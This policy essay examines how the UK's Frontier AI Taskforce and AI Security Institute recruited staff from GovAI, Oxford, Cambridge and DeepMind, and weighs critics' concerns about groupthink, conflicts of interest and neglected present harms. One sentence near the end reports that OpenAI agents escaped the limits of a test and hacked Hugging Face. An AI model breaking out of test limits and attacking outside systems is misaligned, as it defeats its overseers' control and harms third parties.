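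AISI has usually recruited its research directors from universities and AI companies. Gal and Summerfield came from Oxford, while Irving and Mudigonda had worked at Google DeepMind. Mudigonda worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves computer programs. For these jobs, Oxford University mattered much more than GovAI because it had established scientists who could run a research programme.

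A smaller share of the leaders come from GovAI or Oxford than in 2023. By the end of October that year, Ilott, Gal and Leung were all at the Taskforce, and two of the three had come from GovAI or an Oxford department. Three years later, AISI's listed executives are de Zoete, Burnikell, Summerfield and Mudigonda. None is from GovAI, and only Summerfield is an Oxford academic. Leung is still on the list as vice-chair, but AISI doesn't name a new chief technology officer.

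AISI has also begun to choose leaders who already know it. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointments of de Zoete and Burnikell in August, when Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Both men were working on AI for the government in 2023, and Burnikell had been at AISI since it began. The Taskforce had to look outside government for nearly everyone who understood advanced AI. AISI can now promote people who have worked there for three years, so it has less reason to look outside for senior staff, though GovAI may still supply junior staff.

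AISI says its technical staff, now more than 100, have worked at companies, universities and nonprofits, and that its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from Downing Street, national security and start-ups. Former GovAI fellows could be in any of these teams, but AISI doesn't break down its staff numbers by previous employer.

### Henry de Zoete's Oxford post

De Zoete advised Rishi Sunak on AI from 2023 until July 2024, then became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He returned to government in March 2026 as DSIT's investment and AI adviser. His government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, still lists that fellowship and another at Oxford's Saïd Business School.

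The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative belongs to the university and is separate from GovAI, so he isn't a GovAI alumnus. Nor did he come to work on AI for the government through Oxford, since he led the preparations for the Bletchley summit and the creation of AISI before he took up the fellowship. He had also been a special adviser at the Department for Education and had co-founded Look After My Bills, a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. The fellowship kept him in touch with AI policy while he was out of government and may have made him a stronger candidate in 2026, but his time in Downing Street is a simpler explanation for his return.

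His new post gives him direct access to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In late November Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI might soon be developed with little or no human involvement. He asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI published it on 30 November as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter calls both men "AISI's Directors", although Burnikell's title is chief strategy officer.

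### From AISI to GovAI and Oxford

People have moved in the other direction too. John Lidiard is the only person publicly known to have worked on AISI's tests before joining GovAI. He was a senior policy adviser on digital technology, with degrees in English and international security, so he probably helped organise the misuse evaluations or connect them to policy rather than running the experiments. He is a Research Scholar at GovAI, working on UK AI policy.

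A move like this gives GovAI knowledge that it can't easily teach its own fellows. Someone who has helped deliver evaluations knows how long they take, what companies will agree to, and what ministers do with the results. This should make GovAI's advice more practical. GovAI also gains another person who knows officials at AISI.

Others went from government to Oxford instead. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found at DSIT in 2023, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). He later became a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which also took on de Zoete.

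## Why the government could staff up so fast

In its first year under Hogarth, the government's frontier AI team grew from one researcher to more than 30. GovAI's training is one possible reason the government could hire so quickly. Other possible reasons are similar organisations in Cambridge and London, the machine-learning researchers already living in London, a prime minister who wanted results by November, the team's funding, and civil servants who knew how to build a team.

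GovAI's people had worked on AI governance since 2016, and DeepMind had been hiring machine-learning researchers in London for even longer. These existing groups of researchers may explain why the government found people to hire once it started, but not why it started in the summer of 2023 rather than in 2021.

### What GovAI could supply

The best argument for GovAI is that hardly anyone else had the knowledge. Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report on 2023 that governments and companies were "struggling to hire or train the experts they need". By then GovAI had trained a few dozen people, and it had staff it could lend to DSIT. Officials had only months to learn the subject, so a few people who already knew it could have saved them a lot of time.

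Because of the same shortage, those people had other offers. GovAI lists three core staff who left between its previous update and spring 2024, and none went to the UK government. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the independent GovAI, joined the AI company Anthropic as chief of staff to its president. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowship, also went to Anthropic, and Lennart Heim went to RAND.

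### Cambridge and the other suppliers

Two Cambridge University centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, study similar questions. In London, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises officials on extreme risks. Hogarth names neither these three organisations nor GovAI in his 2023 progress reports, so the omissions don't indicate how many people each supplied.

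Researchers at these organisations also worked together. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the existential risk centre, co-wrote GovAI's 2023 report on the risks of releasing powerful models openly. Whittlestone, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. An official who knew one of these researchers could easily have reached the others, so it is hard to credit a recruit to a single organisation.

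ERA, the Cambridge fellowship, is more open than GovAI about who went to AISI. Its alumni page highlights 27 former fellows and lists three of them at AISI: Alexander Davies, Jai Patel and Tom Reed. Davies is probably Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team. ERA doesn't say which year the three were fellows. Xander Davies was only about 22 in the summer of 2023, so he is unlikely to have been one of the first recruits.

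The government also had its own recruitment scheme, the No10 Innovation Fellowship. According to the scheme's *Meet Our Fellows*, it has brought 14 technologists into government from big technology companies, start-ups and universities, and they have worked with bodies including AISI. *Meet Our Fellows* doesn't specify which fellows worked with AISI or when.

Other researchers have come on loan. IAPS's profile *Bill Anderson-Samways* describes a researcher with two Cambridge degrees who works mainly for RAND and is on a part-time secondment to AISI. It places AISI in the Cabinet Office, where the institute moved in 2026, so it is evidence of how AISI finds people now. Like the evidence on GovAI, most of the evidence on these other suppliers shows that people reached AISI, but not that they arrived in 2023.

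### Nitarshan Rajkumar

The best-documented early recruit, Rajkumar, had paused a doctorate at Cambridge. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, recruited him herself, and he was the only researcher Hogarth found at DSIT. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the UK's efforts on AI safety.

When Rajkumar left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years creating AISI, the summit and the AI Research Resource (the government's supercomputing programme for AI researchers). Matt Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in "state capacity in AI" (the government's ability to do this work with its own staff). Hogarth had praised Rajkumar in similar terms a year earlier, so Clifford's praise was probably not just a courtesy to a departing colleague.

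His start date is a little uncertain. Hogarth says he joined DSIT in April 2023, while UKTN says he had advised the ministry and its predecessor for two years, which would mean he started around August 2022. He may have worked part-time before pausing his doctorate. Either way, he was there before Hogarth and before the government announced the summit.

Rajkumar's case is a good test of whether the government needed Oxford, because he had the most important technical job in the ministry at the start and his Oxford fellowship came only after he left government. Nothing published about his career suggests he needed GovAI to get or do the job.

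Herbie Bradley, another Cambridge doctoral student, joined soon afterwards. He writes on his website that he worked for the Taskforce and then AISI from summer 2023 to October 2024. He helped build the team, advised on AI policy, worked on the Bletchley summit and researched model evaluation. Bektimirova introduces him in *The Codemakers* as a former member of AISI's technical staff. He did some of the same kinds of work as Ben Clifford from GovAI, and also technical research, which Clifford isn't known to have done.

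The examples of two people can show that the government didn't have to recruit from Oxford for these jobs, but not that GovAI's people were useless or that the Taskforce could have filled all its other posts with Cambridge students.

### London's machine-learning researchers

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and several of the people AISI wanted had worked there. Hogarth listed DeepMind first when he described the early team's experience. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a research team at DeepMind, had worked on AI and machine learning for ten years before he took his first government job, at AISI, which did not exist in 2022.

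Training at AI companies explains the fast hiring for technical posts better than GovAI does. People can learn to write a policy paper in three months, but learning to run experiments on a frontier model takes longer. Companies like DeepMind had spent years paying people to learn this.

Where there are many researchers, there are also employers who want to keep them. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that leading academics had moved to companies because they could get more money and computing power there. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), he announced an office in San Francisco, partly to "tap global talent". The institute would have had less reason to open that office if London could have supplied everyone it wanted.

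### A deadline, money and experienced officials

The government announced the Taskforce and its £100 million in April 2023. When Hogarth arrived two months later, DSIT still had one frontier AI researcher. Over the next eleven weeks the team grew to ten. The budget hadn't changed, so money alone clearly didn't produce the hiring. Since the announcement, the Taskforce had gained a chair who reported to the prime minister, a new focus on safety, and a summit at which it would have to show results.

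This comparison is crude, because new government teams take time to set up and the government may have spent those two months finding Hogarth. Still, it is the closest thing to a before-and-after test in the record, and it suggests that political backing mattered more than money or the supply of trained people, since GovAI's alumni were as available in April as in July.

Rishi Sunak traces his interest to a 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, he recalled that the pace of progress was "surprising even to them". The record supports his account, though a former prime minister has an obvious reason to present himself as the founder of a successful institute. Sunak announced the summit, had Hogarth report to him, and released one of his senior officials to run the Taskforce.

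The deadline affected other parts of government too. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, worked on frontier AI from April to September. In its paper, the office thanks more than 50 outside experts, who often faced "unreasonable deadlines" (GO-Science, 2023). Civil servants had therefore begun to gather expertise before the Taskforce had a chair.

Political backing also helped with recruitment. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving tells prospective research directors that they would have "lots of access to very senior government decision makers". A researcher who wants to influence policy might take a large pay cut for that, and several of AISI's staff did give up pay packages worth millions of dollars. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026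 it was heading for $900 billion.

A bigger budget could pay for more people, outside partners and computing power. AISI couldn't use it to attract a particular star researcher with a higher salary, because staff below the most senior level could earn at most £145,000 in 2026. But the budget also made the job look secure, which matters to someone thinking of leaving a company for a team that is a few weeks old.

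Much of the civil servants' contribution was removing obstacles, which makes it easy to miss. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, describes some such obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to spot someone with a rare technical skill. Slow security clearance can exclude experts from classified discussions if they haven't lived in Britain for long. An official who knows which rules are flexible can save a new team weeks.

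Hogarth chose Ollie Ilott partly because, he said, Ilott was known for his ability to "recruit and shape best-in-class teams". Besides his COVID work, Ilott had led teams in the Brexit negotiations, where the government also had to move fast. Some of the first ten researchers may have agreed to join before he arrived, so he may not have been responsible for all of the early hiring. The prime minister's data science unit worked with the Taskforce to provide computing infrastructure, so the new researchers didn't have to build everything themselves.

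### Timing

If the government could act because of GovAI alumni, some of them should have been in post before the main decisions. The table lists those decisions and the GovAI alumni or staff publicly known to have been working for DSIT at the time.

| Decision or event in 2023 | Date | GovAI people known to be in post |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million for the Taskforce | 24 April | None |
| Announcement of the summit; Hogarth's appointment | June | None |
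| New name and focus on frontier AI | 7 September | None |
| Announcement of AISI | 26 October | Possibly Jade Leung, who joined that month |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November | Leung, and possibly Ben Clifford |

Leung joined at most a few weeks before Sunak announced AISI. She could have improved the plans for it, but she can't have been the reason the government decided to build a research team, because it had been building one since June. She arrived in time to affect later work, including the approach to testing models that AISI published in February 2024.

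The main gap in the evidence concerns GovAI's unnamed secondees. If one of them was already at DSIT in May or June, drafting plans for the Taskforce or the summit, the timing would support the case for GovAI's influence much better. Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office before every decision in the table, but he worked on regulation, and the government's approach to regulation hardly changed until after he had left.

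### Role

Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. The GovAI people whose work is known mostly did work other than AI research. Ben Clifford and Claire Dennis helped run the scientific report, and GovAI describes its secondees as helping DSIT carry out plans. Leung later took a senior technical post, but her training was in governance.

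GovAI therefore seems to have helped most with policy and project management, where the government already had plenty of capable people. This may understate its value, because Hogarth's job was to build a research team, so he saw hiring researchers as the main problem. The officials preparing the summit had different worries. Working with the Taskforce, they dealt with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level in a few months, and they would have welcomed an assistant who could explain frontier AI to a foreign delegation.

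### Replacement

Most of the known GovAI posts could have gone to someone else. Other officials kept the scientific report going after Clifford and Dennis left, and Bradley worked on the summit without having come from GovAI. Career civil servants have also filled policy posts at AISI:

- Tiffany Perry advised on national security and on what AISI should disclose. She had been private secretary to the Scotland secretary, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Tiffany Perry*.
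- Rebecca Anselmetti manages research strategy on how society can cope with AI. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Rebecca Anselmetti* says she came from DSIT, where she had worked on AI regulation and on the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. She has a master's degree in technology policy from Cambridge.

Leung would have been the hardest to replace. Few people in 2023 had both studied AI governance for years and led governance work at a company building frontier models. But she gained much of that unusual experience at OpenAI, and the Taskforce could have divided her work between a technical manager and a policy specialist, though this would have been slower.

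Speed also makes this test a little unfair to GovAI. A bright official from the Scotland Office could learn AI policy, but perhaps not in time for the November summit, while someone who had already spent three months on the subject in Oxford could start at once. Without GovAI, the plausible loss is therefore a delay of some weeks in a few policy jobs, which would have mattered more before the summit than after it.

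Many of the people who could have replaced GovAI's researchers had worked elsewhere in the field, at DeepMind, Cambridge, RAND or a nonprofit that studies AI safety. If nobody had been working on AI risk before 2023, the government would still have had a summit and a team of generalists by Sunak's deadline, but probably not a group that could test a frontier model within months. The government could recruit trained people from several places, and GovAI was one of the smaller sources of technical staff.

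### The United States had the people too

The United States has many researchers who work on AI governance. GovAI helped train some of them through an eight-week course in early 2023 for current and future American policy specialists. ERA lists a former fellow, Gabriel Mukobi, at the US AI Safety Institute. The United States also has many technical experts, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

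The US government's AI institute is much smaller than Britain's. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the British institute had £360 million (about $480 million) in government money and roughly 100 staff. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million that year. The article gives no staff figure for it.

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, which is about $88 million at the same exchange rate, or about nine times the US institute's $10 million. The $480 million figure covers several years, so comparing it with one year of US funding gives a misleading ratio of 48 to one. A ninefold difference is still very large, given that Britain has a much smaller economy and fewer AI companies.

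The difference probably has more to do with politics than with training. If the supply of experts determined an institute's size, America's should be at least as big. British governments of both main parties have also kept funding AISI. It received £240 million in 2025, under Labour, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The government announced another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office also brought it closer to the centre of government.

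Comparing two countries can't settle the matter, though, because Britain and America differ in how their legislatures approve spending, what they pay officials, how their security agencies work and how their leaders see regulation. An American agency outside the institute could also be doing some of the same testing, in which case the institute's budget would understate the national effort.

The budgets also date from 2025 and 2026, while the question is how Britain hired people in 2023. America wasn't slow to start, since by January 2024 it had its own safety institute and GovAI had joined the group of outside organisations working with it. The two institutes differed more clearly in how much money they received afterwards, which is better evidence of lasting political support than of how recruitment went in the first few months.

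GovAI and the rest of the field may have contributed to the political backing as well as the trained staff. Researchers brief politicians, write open letters and explain the risks to journalists, and some of that may have helped to persuade Sunak. Nobody has shown that GovAI helped to persuade him, and its own researchers attribute his change of mind to ChatGPT, the open letters and the company heads.

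It would help to compare the budgets and early staff of similar bodies in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore with the number of AI governance researchers each country had beforehand. America may also provide a better test. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that resembled the British approach. If it adopts them and the American institute then grows quickly with much the same pool of experts, that would be stronger evidence that political backing explains fast growth than the present gap between the British and American institutes' budgets.

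## Objections to recruiting from a small, connected group

The government could hire quickly in 2023 partly because many people who worked on AI risk already knew one another. Critics saw this closeness as a problem, though they mostly criticized the Taskforce and the Bletchley summit rather than GovAI.

### A shared funder and a shared view of risk

Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, also funded other AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good they can and often think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If the government's new experts came from groups with the same funder and outlook, ministers may have heard one view of AI risk and mistaken it for a consensus.

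Politico made a similar charge in a headline on 14 September 2023, "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) cites the article twice, first for the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from problems like copyright and bias, and later as a sign of public interest in Hogarth's views. But none of the report's findings on recruitment or strategy points to an adviser whose ties to effective altruism changed a policy.

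The peers worried about regulatory capture, where rules come to favour a few companies over the public. They thought this could happen without any lobbying if officials knew too little and relied on a narrow pool of private experts. They also worried about groupthink, where nobody systematically challenges the dominant view. A funder can add to groupthink without telling anyone what to think, because its grants affect who has become an expert by the time a government needs one.

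Some of the suspicion is about effective altruism itself. In Fortune, Roytburg (2025) quotes a defender who laughed off the idea that the movement was a cult, given that it was "saving 50,000 lives a year". That may be a fair defence of the movement's motives, but it doesn't address whether the government heard enough other views.

A better reply is that experts sometimes agree because they are right. The Lords committee was only partly convinced of the danger. It called fears of existential risk exaggerated but wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to the summary in the government's response (Donelan, 2024).

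In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The attack was nowhere near an existential threat, but it makes worries about losing control of AI harder to dismiss as speculation shared within one social circle. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient.

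Most of the recruits also arrived too late to have started the government's shift towards AI safety, since Sunak had announced the summit before Hogarth began hiring. People from the same circles might still have persuaded ministers earlier, from outside government, but a list of appointments wouldn't show that.

The evidence is clearer that the government narrowed its advice by closing older bodies. On 7 July DSIT announced that it had disbanded the AI Council, a group of outside advisers set up in 2019. On 9 September the government disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Taskforce's new board consisted mostly of AI researchers and security officials. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government had "pivoted" to "the tunnel of safety and security risks". Viscount Camrose,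 the AI minister, replied that the government had closed the older bodies to become more agile, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation.

The summit drew similar complaints. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, notes criticism of its "narrow cast list" but gives Sunak credit for trying to lead. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* recalls fears that the government had leaned too far towards effective altruism, but says the programme left a lot of room for discussion.

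The public record shows that policy matched what many of the advisers believed, but not that the recruits changed any decision. Policy would also have matched their beliefs if Sunak had chosen them because he already agreed with them. Drafts of the summit's objectives from before and after an adviser commented would be good evidence of influence, and a minute showing that officials had dropped their own proposal on an adviser's recommendation would be better. Neither the government nor its critics appears to have published anything like this.

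### From AI companies to the body that tests them

In October 2023 the campaign group The Citizens (2023) complained that the people in charge of the Taskforce were "so cosy with Big Tech". The group first cited Paul Christiano's ties to OpenAI. It also asked how the government had chosen the Taskforce's members, and whether they all had to deal with conflicts of interest as Hogarth did. Jade Leung's move from OpenAI that month raised the same issue, because a former employee might go easy on old colleagues or own shares that would lose value after a bad test result.

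Munby (2023), then DSIT's top civil servant, told the Lords committee that all Taskforce appointments had to comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy, and that appointees would come under the standard rules on outside jobs when they left. The government later told the committee that everyone joining AISI's Research Unit had to declare any conflicts, which DSIT would then manage. Ordinary researchers' declarations don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many of them owned shares in AI companies or what they had to do about them.

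Far more is public about Hogarth, who had invested in several AI companies. In June 2023 the UK government said he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Munby and Hogarth signed a statement with the details, but she refused to publish it because it was commercially sensitive. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) came out on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment. In the updated version, DSIT sets out these terms:

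- Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also made arrangements so that he would gain nothing personally from his shares in Stability AI.
- DSIT based the sale price on the shares' value in June 2023, so that he wouldn't profit from anything that happened after he became chair.
- He would take no part in buying decisions that involved companies in which he had a financial interest.
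- He would not share confidential information from the job with his outside interests.

These terms were demanding, especially the fixed price, given how much Anthropic's value has risen since. Hogarth kept his job at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope.

He also sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT didn't consider the company within the Taskforce's scope. Faculty was a Taskforce partner by the end of October 2023. DSIT doesn't give the date of the sale, so he may still have owned the shares when the Taskforce chose the company. In that case, the main safeguard would have been the rule that kept him out of the decision.

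The Lords committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. It found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it thought the public had been told too little, and recommended that the government confirm within six months of any such appointment that the safeguards were in place.

The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, was still dissatisfied in May 2024 and wrote that protection against regulatory capture had to "go beyond declaring interests", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. Donelan (2024) replied in a letter later that month that the government had brought in technical expertise "without compromising our impartiality", and that AISI was not a regulator. The lack of a regulatory role limits what a former company employee at AISI could do for an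 old employer, though a favourable test result might still help the company with ministers or customers.

Some people face stricter rules on jobs after government than others, and their moves get more publicity. DSIT's *Business appointment rules advice, October to December 2023* (2024) covers former staff in two senior civil service grades and special advisers at the same level. A more junior researcher who went to an AI company wouldn't appear in it. Munby's later move did become public. In *Paid application with Arqiva*, Stuart (2026) advised on her application to become a part-time, non-executive director of that company.

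Sunak also became a senior adviser to Anthropic, an AI company. ACOBA, the committee that advised on former ministers' jobs, put conditions on the role, including a limit on what it could involve. The committee stressed that its advice was not an endorsement.

Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit, also took a job at Anthropic. His terms as an adviser to the UK government had barred him from public procurement decisions and required him to make reasonable efforts to sell his stake in Faculty. By 2026 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research with public money, and he planned to stay on while working for Anthropic. On 4 September Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned as chair three days later, saying he didn't want his new job to become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as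 Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Public criticism, rather than the rules, seems to have stopped him from holding both posts.

A job at Anthropic years later doesn't show that Sunak or Clifford favoured the company in 2023. It would be stronger evidence of favouritism if AISI had softened a test report, or given a company an easier test, after a former employee intervened. Nobody appears to have published evidence of either.

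Companies could also influence AISI by controlling its access to their models. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from April 2024 that AISI had not yet managed to test new models extensively before release, despite the agreements companies made at the summit. A company that can withhold its model has more power over the testing than most former employees would.

### Discrimination, work and other present harms

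Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations told Sunak in a letter that the event had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They wanted more attention to threats "in the here and now", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the trade union body TUC and the Open Rights Group. The letter was about the summit rather than the Taskforce's hiring, but critics made much the same complaint about both.

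The Taskforce had some people working on AI's social effects, including Rumman Chowdhury as well as Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, both on loan from the Collective Intelligence Project. AISI later set up a unit to study AI's effects on society. But none of the 20 people Hogarth named in his 2023 reports came from a trade union, and the original advisory board had no specialist in discrimination or employment.

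The Lords committee urged the government to give AISI a more balanced group of advisers, "including ethicists and social scientists". Donelan replied in April 2024 that AISI had already "partnered with societal researchers and ethicists" and worked with a separate DSIT unit that drew on AI ethics experts. She said AISI would also appoint a range of "sociotechnical" experts, who study technology together with its social setting. She said AISI already had 30 technical experts, but she gave no figure for ethicists or social scientists and named none.

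The government was also working on present harms outside AISI. Angela McLean, its chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the government's work was still balanced despite the change in rhetoric. The committee acknowledged several programmes that supported her view, including a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI. AISI was due to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. Comparing the two sums exaggerates the imbalance, because one was for a single competition and the other was for several years of a whole institute's work, but AISI's subject did have the larger new institution behind it.

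AISI's February 2025 statement that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech strengthened the critics' case. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the institute's new name reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". In October, Lloyd (2025) also listed risks from autonomous systems in *AI Security Institute*. Some of the risks AISI works on already have victims, including fraud and child sexual abuse, both of which Kyle named. The institute's focus included harms like these, but it gave much less attention to discrimination by AI systems that weren't being used to commit crimes.

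The choice to leave out bias and free speech is hard to blame on the people hired in 2023. A minister from a different party announced it more than a year after the summit, and he may have had political reasons for it. If AISI's researchers had rejected a proposal to test models for discrimination, the proposal and their reasons for rejecting it might be evidence that recruitment mattered, but no such proposal appears to be public.

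Figures for staff and spending on each type of risk would also help, especially from before and after a specialist joined. Ministers told the Lords committee that AISI's £35.5 million budget for 2023–24 was about 87% capital and 13% running costs such as pay, but their breakdown didn't show how much went to each risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Chowdhury's arrival moved any money or staff towards the harms the critics cared about.
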